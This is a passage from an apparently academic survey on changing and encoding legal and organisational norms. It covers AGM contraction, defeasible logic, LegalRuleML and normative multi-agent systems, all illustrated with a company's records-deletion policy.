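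Contraction rarely has a unique result. Suppose the rule base contains a definition, "an account with a closing date is closed", and r1, "the company must delete the record of a closed account". Read as plain conditionals, they imply that the company must delete the record of any account with a closing date. The company no longer wants that conclusion because some customers whose accounts have closing dates have come back. It can drop either the definition or r1. Both removals are minimal, since restoring the dropped clause would bring back the unwanted duty. But dropping the definition also disables every other clause about closed accounts, such as one on final invoices, while dropping r1 means that the company need not delete any record.

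AGM leaves this choice to a selection function, which picks among the largest subsets that do not imply the unwanted sentence. The result is the intersection of the selected subsets, so a function that selects all of them here removes both clauses. A hierarchy of regulations can determine which clause to remove if the two differ in rank. A longer chain of clauses has more candidates for removal, because removing any one of them is enough to break it.

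### Conclusions and clauses

People change a policy by editing its clauses, whereas AGM theory operates on everything the clauses imply. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the difference in the first part of *Changing Legal Systems* (2008) with a contraction for defeasible logic that computes all the conclusions, deletes the unwanted one and generates a new rule base from the rest. This contraction satisfies all the AGM postulates, which are the theory's conditions for rational change.

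They apply the procedure to a tax law under which people with a high income pay the top rate. Nino has a high income, so he pays it. If one then corrects the evidence by retracting the claim that his income is high, the procedure changes the law itself, so that people pay the top rate whatever they earn. In the records policy, retracting the claim that an account is closed would likewise turn r1 into an unconditional duty to delete.

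The postulate that contraction never adds a conclusion also fails for ordinary exceptions. If the company withdraws the claim that a record is on hold, r2 no longer applies, and r1 yields a new duty to delete the record. According to Governatori and Rotolo, this happens in every sceptical non-monotonic formalism.

The later paper *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) brings AGM closer to the text by replacing AGM's sentences with pairs of formulas that represent rules. Maranhão et al. (2023) distinguish a rule's validity, meaning whether it belongs to the system, from its efficacy. A repeal usually raises questions about both. AGM seems better suited to changes in validity, while methods that edit rules directly seem better suited to blocking or enabling a rule's effects.

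### Three ways to change r1

Suppose two customers, Ahmed and Brandt, closed their accounts on 1 February 2026, and neither record was on hold. Under r1 the company had to delete both. It deleted Ahmed's record on 10 March but had not yet deleted Brandt's on 1 April, when it changed r1. The change could be a derogation (an exception to r1), an abrogation (repeal for the future) or an annulment (cancellation with retroactive effect):

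| Change on 1 April | Brandt's record, still on the server | Ahmed's record, already deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation: the records of business customers go to the archive instead | The company must still delete it, unless Brandt is a business customer | r1 required the deletion |
| Abrogation: r1 no longer applies from today | The duty may survive, but newly closed accounts create no such duty | r1 required the deletion |
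| Annulment: the company cancels r1 from the start | The company has no duty to delete it and never had one | The company never had a duty to delete it |

*Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, 2005) formalises a derogation as two new rules. The first has r1's condition plus the condition "business customer", and concludes that the company must archive the record. The second is a defeater with the same conditions, which blocks the duty to delete. Without the defeater, both duties would apply, because archiving and deleting are separate atoms and do not contradict each other.

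Under abrogation, whether the company must still delete Brandt's record depends on the kind of duty r1 creates. Governatori and colleagues distinguish duties that persist until something ends them, such as paying for the damage after a car crash, from duties that last only as long as their conditions, such as not speaking loudly while in church. If r1 creates a persistent duty, the company must still delete the record after the repeal; otherwise, the duty ends when r1 is repealed.

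Lawyers treat some effects of an abrogated norm differently from others. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a 2006 norm classes anyone who earns less than 5,000 euros a year as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the state retroactively abrogates the first norm, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and grants medical aid to the needy. Jurists may argue that someone who earned 4,000 euros keeps the house but no longer counts as needy, and so gets no medical aid. Whoever repeals the first norm should therefore specify which of its effects survive.

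Annulment cannot restore Ahmed's record, but it removes the justification for deleting it. If another clause obliged staff to keep customer records unless the policy required deletion, the 10 March deletion would retroactively become a breach.

### Time in force and viewpoint

The simplest way to implement a repeal is to delete r1 from the rule base. This works for annulment, but it also removes the past effects that an abrogation should preserve. To make a retroactive change, one could undo all later amendments, change the old policy and redo the amendments. Governatori and Rotolo object that this produces two different versions of the same past policy. They repeated their negative verdict on such methods in a longer 2010 article. Rotolo (2010) softened this verdict in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, arguing that under some restrictions editing the rules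 can capture significant aspects of all three kinds of change.

Temporal defeasible logic attaches dates to the rules instead. In the notation of Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, r1 becomes:

(c : t ⇒ O d : t′) : t″ @ v

The account is closed at t, the duty holds at t′, and r1 is in force at t″. The last date, v, is the viewpoint, the date from which one looks at the rule base. Each viewpoint selects one version of the whole policy, with its own complete timeline. A retroactive change alters the past part of the timeline in the new version and leaves earlier versions unchanged.

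The second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, also by Governatori and Rotolo, describes how a program answers a question about a given day:

1. It retrieves the version for the chosen viewpoint, including earlier entries that persist.
2. It keeps the rules that were in force on the day in question.
3. It checks whether their conditions held at the required times, then tests opposing rules and the ranking as usual.

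The program must also prove that each rule it uses still exists with that content, because other rules, called meta-rules, can modify it.

Now suppose the company annuls r1 on 1 April with effect from 1 January 2026. An auditor asks whether deletion of Brandt's record was required on 1 March, which falls after the closure on 1 February but before the annulment.

| Viewpoint | What the program finds | Answer |
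|---|---|---|
| 1 March | r1 has been in force since 2024, the account has been closed since 1 February, and no opposing rule applies | Yes (+∂ O d) |
| 1 April | A meta-rule has emptied r1 from 1 January onwards, and nothing else supports deletion | No (−∂ O d) |

If the company had abrogated r1 on 1 April with effect from that day, the answer would be yes from both viewpoints.

Both answers in the table are correct, but they serve different purposes. It seems fair to judge a clerk who did not delete the record on 1 March by the policy of that day, under which she breached r1. Whether anyone should delete the record now depends on the current version. The logic separates the two questions, but the company has to decide which viewpoint its disciplinary rules use.

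An annulment must also cancel duties that depend on the annulled one. Suppose another clause requires staff to delete the backup whenever they have a duty to delete the record. That clause is still in force, so in a system where conclusions carry over between versions, the duty to delete the backup would remain even after the duty to delete the record was annulled. Governatori and Rotolo add rules that mark every dependent conclusion as annulled unless it has independent support, such as the customer's own request to erase the backup. In their example, annulling one of four rules takes eight additional rules, while abrogating it takes one.

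They represent an abrogated rule by ⊥, the "void" rule, which stays in the system but has no effects, and an annulled one by ∅, the "empty" rule. The 2005 paper instead uses ⊥ for annulment. A company that moves its rule base between tools should check which convention each tool follows, since confusing them would turn abrogations into annulments or vice versa.

Changes can conflict just as norms can. If the legal department annuls r1 on the same day that the records office adds an exception to it, the exception has no rule left to limit. Governatori and colleagues list a dozen such combinations, which conflict only if both changes apply at the same instant. The program resolves these conflicts with the superiority relation. A change can also depend on an uncertain event. For example, the company could enter an annulment that takes effect only if the board approves it.

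### Changing only the ranking

A department that lacks the power to edit a clause may still be able to argue that another clause prevails. The 2012 paper *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* describes a couple affected by cystic fibrosis who sought in vitro fertilisation to have a healthy child. Italian law allowed assisted reproduction only in cases of sterility, and the couple were not sterile. The Italian judge ranked the statute above the common medical practice of 15 European countries and refused the couple's request. The European Court of Human Rights reversed the ranking, which changed the outcome even though the facts and the rules in the formal model stayed the same.

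Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues distinguish three aims of such a revision: to stop a conclusion from following, to replace it with its opposite, or to establish one that did not follow before. These correspond roughly to AGM's contraction, revision and expansion. Some conclusions follow under every possible ranking. For instance, once somebody has deleted a held record, reordering r1 to r4 cannot remove the duty to tell counsel, because no clause opposes r4.

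As mentioned earlier, deciding whether a suitable ranking exists is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, into a set of defeasible rules. Checking a proposed ranking is easy because Maher's algorithm computes the conclusions under the old and new rankings in linear time. An auditor who receives both rankings therefore does not have to search for a suitable one.

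As with contraction, several revisions can produce the same result. Take the earlier case in which counsel has released the hold and the marketing guideline r5 tells staff to keep the records of former customers. The ranking is r3 > r2, r2 > r1 and r1 > r5, so the company must delete the record. If it wants to keep released records instead, it has at least two options:

- It can reverse r3 > r2, so that r2 defeats both rules for deletion.
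- It can reverse r1 > r5 and add r5 > r3, so that the marketing guideline defeats both.

Both options yield a duty to keep the released record, but the second also stops the deletion of ordinary records that were never on hold, because r5 now beats r1 everywhere. Someone who tests only the case that prompted the change will not notice the difference.

AGM's recovery postulate requires that removing a sentence and adding it again restore everything in the original set. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues show that this fails for rankings of rules, because one can restore a lost conclusion by adding a different priority from the one that originally supported it. They add that anyone who has kept track of all the changes can retrace them.

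### Replaying an old decision

To replay a decision of 1 March, an auditor needs the rule base as it stood on that day and the inputs that the program had. The company therefore has to store:

- every version of each rule, with the date of its entry and the period for which it is in force
- the superiority relation, with the same dates
- every change, including its type, its effective date and the effects that survive it
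- the facts, with the date from which each was true and the date on which the system received it
- the version of the reasoner and its settings, such as those for ambiguity, team defeat and the persistence of duties

The ranking of rules needs its own dates because it can change while the rules stay the same. Governatori and Rotolo model South East Queensland's 2007 water restrictions as a general ban on watering gardens and two permissions, one for odd-numbered houses and one for even-numbered houses. Which rule prevails depends on the day of the week.

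For facts, the two dates can determine who was at fault. Suppose counsel placed Ahmed's record on hold on 5 March, but the register did not show the hold until 12 March, and the program deleted the record on 10 March. Given what the register showed on 10 March, r1 required the deletion, but given what it showed on 12 March, r2 had forbidden it. If the register stores only the date of the hold, the log will suggest that the program deleted the record when the register already showed the hold.

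Markup for legal rules can include some of these dates, and an agent's log can include a hash of the policy version it used. The company does not need to store every conclusion, since a program can recompute them, but it should keep the original answer for comparison. It also has to keep the closing date of Ahmed's account after deleting her record, because otherwise nobody can check that r1 applied. The company should therefore state whether an audit entry counts as part of the record that r1 requires it to delete.

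## LegalRuleML and tracing each rule to its clause

An auditor who replays a deletion will find r2 in the log and want to read the sentence it encodes. This is easy if r2 comes only from Legal Hold Procedure 2.2, but much harder if an engineer has merged several clauses into one rule, because no single sentence then shows whether the rule is right. Researchers in AI and law use the term isomorphism for a clause-by-clause correspondence between the structure of the formal rules and that of the source text.

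### One clause, one or more rules

Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, start from five conditions that Karpf set out in 1989. The rule base must represent each source separately, preserve its structure, and preserve the references between sources. It must also keep the rules separate from the parts of the program that handle queries and facts. If the law includes procedural rules, the system must run in the order they prescribe. Bench-Capon and Coenen do not insist on this last condition, because it mixes how a program represents the law with how it behaves. Their own main requirement is that every rule derive from a single self-contained unit of the source, though one clause may produce several rules.

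The formal language often requires several rules for one clause. Suppose a clause says that an account counts as closed if and only if the customer asks or the account is dormant and a manager approves. In a language without "or", the encoder writes one rule for the customer's request, another for the dormant account, and perhaps a third to say that nothing else closes an account. The encoder also has to decide whether a manager must approve the customer's request. For clauses of this form, Bench-Capon and Coenen recommend an intermediate version that mirrors the text one to one and records such decisions. A program then compiles it into executable rules.

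### The British Nationality Act program

A forerunner of this idea is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, in which Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 act into rules that an extended version of the programming language Prolog could run. They valued rules that closely resembled the text because the resemblance increases confidence in the program and makes it easier to maintain. Where the act used vague terms, the program could give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They also said that the internal rules of organisations have exactly the same character as legislation, and suggested building payroll software directly from tax law and the company's pension and holiday rules.

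Later sections of the act repeatedly forced them to revise what they had already written:

- Section 1(3) concerns people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the rules had to record when and under which subsection a person became a citizen.
- Section 48 covers children born after a parent's death. This took only a few additional rules.
- Section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry. "x is a parent of y" therefore had to become "x is a parent of y on date z", in every rule that mentioned parents.

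Keeping a definition separate saves work when only its content changes. Bench-Capon and Gordon, in *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, give the example of pensionable age. If one section defines it and the others refer to that section, equalising the age for men and women takes a single edit. But if the definition gains a date, as "parent" did, every rule that uses it needs one too. In the records policy, if customers could reopen accounts, r1, r2 and r3 would all have to specify when the account was closed.

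### Separate exceptions or one long condition

The encoding used so far keeps each clause as a rule of its own:

- r1: c ⇒ O d
- r2: c, h ⇒ O ¬d
- r3: c, h, g ⇒ O d
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

An engineer could instead fold all the exceptions into the conditions of two strict rules:

- c ∧ (¬h ∨ g) → O d
- c ∧ h ∧ ¬g → O ¬d

If all the facts are known, both versions give the same answers for the ordinary record, the held record and the released one. They differ when somebody changes the policy. Suppose the legal department adds a clause under which the company must also delete a held record once a court order (o) has ended the case. The first version needs one new rule and one new entry in the ranking. In the second version, someone must add o to the first condition and ¬o to the second condition. If they forget the second edit, the company must both delete such a record and keep it.

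The folded rules are also harder to check. Each one combines three clauses from two documents, so a lawyer has to read all three to confirm it, and a log that cites the rule does not show which clause decided the case.

The first version also has a gap, because the entry r2 > r1 is not based on any clause. The two documents do not mention each other, as often happens when exceptions are spread across several texts. Under Bench-Capon and Coenen's demand, an entry without a source should not be in the rule base. The company could add a clause saying that the Legal Hold Procedure prevails, or at least record who decided on the ranking and when. An auditor could then tell what the policy states from what the encoder added.

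### Benefits and the problem of messy sources

Bench-Capon and Coenen developed their approach on a system for compensation claims against British Coal. Their figures for new judgments, regulations, instructions, policy decisions and changes in expert knowledge add up to as many as 100 changes a year, at unpredictable times. With an isomorphic rule base, a maintainer can trace each changed passage to its rules and edit only those. An expert can compare one fragment at a time with its source, and the program can show users the guidance attached to the clause they are dealing with.

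The evidence for these benefits was thin. It came from one pilot, which three developers produced in six person-months, and two of them had never built a legal system of this kind. Bench-Capon and Coenen acknowledge that a single case proves nothing and that only extensive empirical work could determine whether the benefits are real.

Marek Sergot objected that repeated amendments can leave legislation so disorganised that a faithful rule base would be disorganised too. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that the next amendment will change the existing text, not the engineer's tidier version, and that lawyers already know the existing text. This is convincing for statutes, which the engineer cannot change. A company can rewrite its own policy, so it should probably tidy the text before encoding it. It also has to choose which text to encode. British benefit officers often worked from departmental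 manuals instead of the legislation, and records clerks may similarly rely on a handbook. A rule base that follows the handbook will be easier for them to understand, but it cannot change until somebody updates the handbook.

### Several faithful encodings of the same clauses

Bench-Capon and Gordon show that isomorphism leaves important choices open. They encode part of German family law, under which close relatives must support each other. Four further provisions, one of them from a different statute, remove the duty if the person is not needy, if the relative cannot afford it, if the need results from the person's own immoral behaviour, or if support would cause undue hardship. One of their encodings folds everything into a single rule. The other three are isomorphic:

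| Encoding | How it treats the four exceptions |
|---|---|
| Conflicting rules | Each is an argument that there is no duty |
| Exclusion | Each stops the general rule from applying |
| Mixed | Lack of need and lack of means exclude the general rule, while immorality and hardship argue against the duty |

In Bench-Capon and Gordon's test case, Gertrude is needy and her relative Max cannot afford to support her. None of the encodings establishes that Max has a duty to support her, but the explanations differ. The encoding with conflicting rules produces an argument for the duty and one against it, and neither the duty nor its absence meets the standard of proof. With exclusion, Max only has to answer that the general rule does not apply to him. The encodings also suit different office procedures. Under the mixed encoding, clerks can check need and income routinely and leave immorality and hardship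 for an appeal. Bench-Capon and Gordon conclude that representing legislation "will never be a mechanical process".

The same choice arises in the records policy, where an encoder could write r2 as a duty to keep the record or as an exclusion of r1. The exclusion would leave the company free to delete the record. The wording "must not delete" supports encoding a duty, but both versions trace back to clause 2.2. Isomorphism therefore helps an auditor find the sentence to compare with the rule, but does not guarantee that the encoder interpreted it correctly.

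Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) go further and question literal translation itself. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, they criticise the 1986 paper for treating ambiguities as problems of implementation instead of questions of legal interpretation. They cite a study that found 48 readings of one two-sentence provision, and another in which coders with similar legal training encoded the same text very differently. In their own project, they encoded an Australian statute on the design and distribution of financial products, along with the regulator's guide to it. Where a plain reading gave no definite answer, they used three approaches, or "mindsets", one focused on technological solutions, one on the internal coherence of the law, and one on the purpose of the rule.

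The three approaches could give different results for the phrase "written release" in clause 2.5. A technological approach might accept only an entry in the release system. Someone concerned with coherence would check what "written" means elsewhere in the procedure. Someone concerned with purpose would ask whether counsel meant to give up the evidence, and might accept the chat message "fine to let that one go".

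Legal translators have argued about similar choices for more than a century. Critics attacked Rossel's 1907 French version of the Swiss Civil Code for putting clear communication ahead of exact syntax. Translators later accepted that no version can preserve everything in the original, so they have to choose what to preserve. An encoder must make the same choice. Drafters sometimes leave a phrase ambiguous because they could not agree, and an encoder who picks one meaning settles the dispute without the authority to do so. But a strictly literal encoding of r1 and r2 yields two conflicting duties and no ranking.

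These doubts are more about reading clauses literally than about tracing rules to them. A rule based on the purpose of clause 2.5 can still link to clause 2.5 alone. If the reading relies on guidance from another document, Bench-Capon and Gordon advise encoding that guidance as a separate item, so that the company can withdraw it without changing the clause.

### What LegalRuleML can express

LegalRuleML is a markup language for recording rules of this kind together with their sources. OASIS, a standards organisation, approved it on 30 August 2021. It extends RuleML, a general XML format for rules. Monica Palmirani and Guido Governatori, whose work on defeasible logic and norm change appeared above, chaired the committee. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) provides several kinds of statement, which cover most of the records policy:

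| Statement | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Defines a concept | A duplicate does not count as a record |
| Prescriptive | Obliges, forbids or permits | r1, r2, r3 |
| Factual | Records a fact | The account is closed |
| Override | Ranks one rule above another | r2 > r1 |
| Penalty | States a sanction or correction | The duty to tell counsel |
| Reparation | Links a penalty to the norm whose breach triggers it | The link from that duty to r2 |

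In LegalRuleML, a rule can be strict, defeasible or a defeater. The encoder can set this strength for the rule in general or only within a "context", so the same rule may be strict in one jurisdiction and defeasible in another. The deontic operators are obligation, prohibition, permission and right, and the encoder can specify which party bears each one. A right gives one party a permission and places duties on others so that the first party can exercise it. The encoder can also link to an external definition, for example to mark an obligation as an achievement or a maintenance obligation.

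In LegalRuleML, compensation chains are called "suborder lists". A separate penalty statement lets one penalty clause apply to many duties, as contracts often require, without being copied into each rule. The reparation link is explicit, so a company that does not regard telling counsel as compensation for destroying evidence can encode r4 as an ordinary prescriptive statement and omit the link.

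Temporal parameters record when a rule, or a single atom in it, comes into force, takes effect or becomes applicable. They don't cover times mentioned in the norm's content, so r4's 24-hour deadline has to go into the rule itself. Other elements record the authority behind a rule and its jurisdiction, which can be a territory or a subject matter. The authority behind r2 would be the company's legal department, and the rule's jurisdiction might be customer records.

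LegalRuleML allows many-to-many links between rules and sources, so several clauses can contribute to one rule, which Bench-Capon and Coenen prohibit. An engineer could encode the folded version of the records policy in valid LegalRuleML and attach all three clauses to each rule, so a company that wants isomorphism has to require it separately.

LegalRuleML's Alternatives element stores mutually exclusive encodings of the same text. The company could store clause 2.5 both as a duty to delete the released record and as a defeater that only lifts the ban, and use the context to select one. The rejected reading would stay in the file, where an auditor could see that somebody had considered it.

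The following fragment encodes r1, r2 and the override between them. It omits the namespace declarations and uses invented identifiers that begin with "pol":

```xml
<lrml:LegalSources>
  <lrml:LegalSource key="s31" sameAs="pol:RecordsPolicy-3.1"/>
  <lrml:LegalSource key="s22" sameAs="pol:LegalHold-2.2"/>
</lrml:LegalSources>

<lrml:Associations>
  <lrml:Association>
    <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#s31"/>
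    <lrml:toTarget keyref="#r1"/>
  </lrml:Association>
  <lrml:Association>
    <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#s22"/>
    <lrml:toTarget keyref="#r2"/>
  </lrml:Association>
</lrml:Associations>

<lrml:Statements>
  <lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="r1">
    <ruleml:Rule key="rule1">
      <lrml:hasStrength><lrml:DefeasibleStrength key="d1"/></lrml:hasStrength>
      <ruleml:if>
        <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="pol:closed"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
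      </ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:then><lrml:SuborderList><lrml:Obligation>
        <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="pol:delete"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
      </lrml:Obligation></lrml:SuborderList></ruleml:then>
    </ruleml:Rule>
  </lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

  <lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="r2">
    <ruleml:Rule key="rule2">
      <lrml:hasStrength><lrml:DefeasibleStrength key="d2"/></lrml:hasStrength>
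      <ruleml:if><ruleml:And>
        <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="pol:closed"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
        <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="pol:onHold"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
      </ruleml:And></ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:then><lrml:SuborderList><lrml:Prohibition>
        <ruleml:Atom><ruleml:Rel iri="pol:delete"/><ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var></ruleml:Atom>
      </lrml:Prohibition></lrml:SuborderList></ruleml:then>
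    </ruleml:Rule>
  </lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

  <lrml:OverrideStatement>
    <lrml:Override over="#r2" under="#r1"/>
  </lrml:OverrideStatement>
</lrml:Statements>
```

Each rule links to one clause, but the override links to none. Few lawyers would want to check a policy in this form, so a company would also need a readable display. LegalRuleML allows a plain-language paraphrase beside each rule, but someone has to keep the paraphrase consistent with the rule.

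### A notation without an engine

OASIS describes LegalRuleML as independent of any legal ontology or logic framework. The file does not define what counts as a closed account or fix how a program should reason with the rules. The specification describes defeasible reasoning as sceptical, but its vocabulary has no terms for ambiguity blocking, ambiguity propagation or team defeat. Two engines could therefore load the same file and reach different conclusions about the record whose hold is in dispute. A company that exchanges such files with an auditor also has to name the engine and its settings.

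This neutrality lets people who prefer different logics share a format. DAPRECO, a research project on data protection compliance, used LegalRuleML to encode provisions of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Its rules follow a version of input/output logic, not defeasible logic. The project shows that the notation can handle a substantial regulation, but not that companies use the encoded rules to make decisions.

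Other evidence of adoption comes mainly from the people who developed the standard. OASIS (2021) listed four statements of use when it opened the public review that June. They came from Swansea University, the Australian research organisation CSIRO Data61, the CIRSFID centre in Bologna, and Livio Robaldo, who also worked on DAPRECO. Each of the three institutions employed an editor of the specification. Swansea had worked with the University of Paris and the office that drafts legislation for the Scottish Government, which suggests some interest outside the committee.

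In July 2026 the OECD opened a consultation on "Law as Code", meaning machine-executable versions of the law in force that the state authorises and shares as public infrastructure. At present each authority and vendor translates the same law separately, and the results can differ. Under the proposal, the code would stay linked to the legal text, the text would remain binding, and discretionary elements would stay visible instead of silently becoming fixed rules. The OECD lists earlier initiatives in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

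The consultation document also claims that Law as Code does not affect the interpretation of the law. This is hard to reconcile with the German example, where each encoding distributed the burden of proof differently. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver warns that people may wrongly treat the output of a benefits calculator as legally accurate. An authorised encoding would probably carry even more weight. Diver orders the uses of such code by their effect on law, from metadata for searching legal texts to digital rules that a legislature enacts and a machine enforces. LegalRuleML can serve as metadata for the records policy, but once the overnight program uses the encoded rules to delete files, the encoder's reading of each clause affects which ones are deleted.

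Catala and OpenFisca are alternatives that produce running programs. Catala, which Diver classes as a domain-specific language, is designed mainly for tax and benefit law. Programmers write each piece of code directly beneath the passage of law it implements, and they can mark one definition as an exception to another, much as in prioritised default logic. If two unranked exceptions apply to the same case, the program reports an error instead of choosing between them. OpenFisca, an open-source engine that began in France, calculates taxes and benefits with formulas written in Python. The formulas and rates can have dates and references to the law, but exceptions are ordinary program conditions, so r1 to r3 would probably be folded into one formula. Both tools are better suited to calculations, such as the amount of a benefit, than to duties that someone can breach. Neither has built-in operators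 for obligation or reparation, so the company would have to program the connection between r2 and r4 itself.

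## Norms in multi-agent systems

Encoding a clause does not ensure that anyone follows it, and compliance is a central problem in multi-agent systems, where several programs, and sometimes people, pursue their own goals in a shared environment. For example, the operator of an online market may admit trading programs from many companies without being able to inspect their code, so it can only publish rules and react to what the programs do. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, therefore want norms to exclude disruptive behaviour without prescribing the design of agents. An article in the Journal of Applied Logics (2017) describes normative multi-agent systems as ones with explicit norms that the agents can decide whether to follow.

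### Blocking a breach or responding to it

An operator can make a breach impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or leave it possible and punish it, which they call enforcement. For example, a file server regiments r2 if it rejects every command to delete a held record, and a company enforces r2 if it lets clerks delete records but checks the log and disciplines offenders.

Regimentation seems right for r2, since punishment can't restore destroyed evidence. However, the server can only check the hold register, so it would still allow a deletion if the hold was entered late, as it was for Ahmed's record. Regimentation also suits prohibitions better than duties. A server can refuse to delete a file, but it can guarantee r4 only by sending the message to counsel itself. Someone also has to resolve the conflicts between norms first, because a server that regimented both r1 and r2 could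 neither delete the held record nor keep it.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that only small, controlled environments allow a complete list of constraints. Elsewhere, an agent sometimes acts responsibly by breaking a norm. In one example, a robot guide dog should obey its user but refuses a command to cross because a car is running a red light. They also warn that once people's conduct moves online, it is tempting to regiment it simply because doing so is easy.

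### One office in three organisation models

Suppose the records office consists of three software agents, a head and two clerks, and deals with another agent acting for counsel. Three well-known models would describe this office differently.

**MOISE+**, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002, has three specifications. The structural specification lists the roles, the size of each group and the links between roles, such as the head's authority over the clerks. The functional specification breaks a shared goal into smaller goals and groups these into missions. Processing a closed account could consist of checking the hold register and then deleting or keeping the record. The deontic specification states which roles must or may take on which missions. Because it connects roles with missions rather than single acts, r2 would mostly appear in the plan, as a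 check before any deletion. In an early implementation, a manager agent keeps track of the organisation and rejects changes that violate its structure, such as a third clerk joining, but a clerk can still neglect a mission.

**OperA** (Virginia Dignum, 2004) separates what the organisation wants from how agents achieve it. Each role has objectives and norms, and a scene describes an interaction by its required results. An agent accepts a social contract when it takes on a role, and the agents in a scene agree on a further contract about how they will work together. Here r2 is a norm of the clerk's role, and a particular clerk's contract can add terms, such as whom to ask when counsel is away. Agents in institutional roles monitor the contracts, which can include sanctions.

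**Electronic institutions**, developed mainly by researchers in Barcelona, treat all agent actions as messages. A scene is a protocol that fixes who may send which message at each point. In the records office, a clerk could send "delete" only after the register had sent "no hold". Every agent communicates through one of the institution's own programs, called a governor, which blocks messages the protocol does not allow.

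| Model | Where r2 appears | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| MOISE+ | In the plan for closed accounts | A manager that guards the structure; clerks can still neglect missions |
| OperA | In the clerk's role and contract | Agents with monitoring roles |
| Electronic institution | In the order of permitted messages | A governor for each agent, before the message arrives |

The governor gives the firmest guarantee, but only for acts that go through it. A clerk with direct access to the disk can delete the record without sending any message. OperA would let the clerk breach r2 and provides a contract for judging the breach, so OperA has an obvious place for r4. The Barcelona model was also linked to practice outside simulations. It grew out of a study of a fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes, and a later system, MASFIT, was designed to let buyers' agents bid in real fish auctions.

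### Curtailing one of two norms

None of these models alone determines whether r1 or r2 prevails. In *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, a forerunner of the 2009 article, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a method that finds the overlap between two norms and removes it from one of them. Their norms specify an agent, a role, an action with variables, constraints on those variables, and the dates when the norm was declared, takes effect and expires.

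One example concerns placing a sensor on a grid. An obligation covers positions with X from 10 to 50 and Y from 5 to 45, and a prohibition covers X from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. Each norm covers a rectangle, and they conflict where the rectangles overlap. If the obligation takes precedence there, the prohibition still applies in two strips, one with X below 10 and one with X above 50.

The method has no separate place for conditions, so the account's status and the hold have to become variables of the action. Leaving out agents and roles, since both clauses bind everyone, we get:

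- r1: O delete(R, S, H), with S = closed
- r2: F delete(Q, T, K), with T = closed and K = held

The program then tests for a conflict in three steps:

1. It looks for a substitution that makes the two actions identical, which logicians call unification. Replacing Q, T and K with R, S and H does this.
2. It checks that the constraints can hold together. They can, when S = closed and H = held.
3. It checks that the norms are in force at the same time, which has been true since 2024.

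To curtail r1, the program makes a copy of it for each constraint in r2 and adds the negation of that constraint to the copy. The copy with S = closed and S ≠ closed can never apply, so the program discards it. The other copy, with S = closed and H ≠ held, replaces r1, so the duty to delete now covers only records without a hold.

Curtailing r2 instead removes the ban on deleting held records altogether. The only constraint in r1 is S = closed, so the program adds S ≠ closed to r2, which already requires S = closed, and no case can satisfy both. An earlier version of the method would have done this, because it always curtailed prohibitions to keep the agents' options open. Kollingbaum and colleagues instead let the designer write policies that specify which norm to curtail. Their sample policy favours the newer norm, and a similar policy for duties would also remove r2. The company therefore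 has to write a policy that protects legal holds. The published algorithm does not specify what happens to a conflict that no policy covers.

Curtailment thus automates the edit to r1 that someone would otherwise make by hand, and the edit is reversible. The program stores the history of the norms, so if the company repeals r2, the program returns to the state before r2 and adopts all the later norms again, which restores r1 in full. While r2 is in force, however, the curtailed r1 no longer matches clause 3.1, so an auditor needs both the original rule and the policy that changed it.

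Norms about different actions can conflict. If shredding a disk amounts to deleting every record on it, a permission to shred conflicts with r2. The program finds this conflict only if someone has written down the relation between the two actions. Similar statements can extend an agent's norms to those it delegates work to, so a contractor who deletes files for the records office would also be subject to r2.

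### Checking before or during operation

*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, compares methods that detect conflicts at design time, before the system runs, with those that detect them at run time. A design-time check could have found the overlap between r1 and r2 before the company deleted anything. A run-time check can also cover norms that agents acquire as they act, such as a duty to pay that arises from a sale, but the agents or the system must then resolve the conflict immediately.

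All the methods could find direct conflicts between norms about the same behaviour. They could find indirect conflicts, such as the one over shredding, only if a designer stated how actions, roles or groups are related. Every detection method compared norms two at a time. Suppose one clause requires staff to store a record on the server or in the vault, another bars it from the server, and a third bars it from the vault. Staff can obey any two of these clauses but not all three, so a pairwise check finds no conflict.

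The short version of the survey, by Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018), divides the ways of resolving conflicts into those that rank the norms and those that adjust them, as curtailment does. Most proposals rank them. Most of the algorithms that the full survey could analyse run in linear or polynomial time, but adopting and removing norms under the 2009 curtailment method takes exponential time in the worst case. The survey found no single best method and almost no work on the ethics of norm conflicts.

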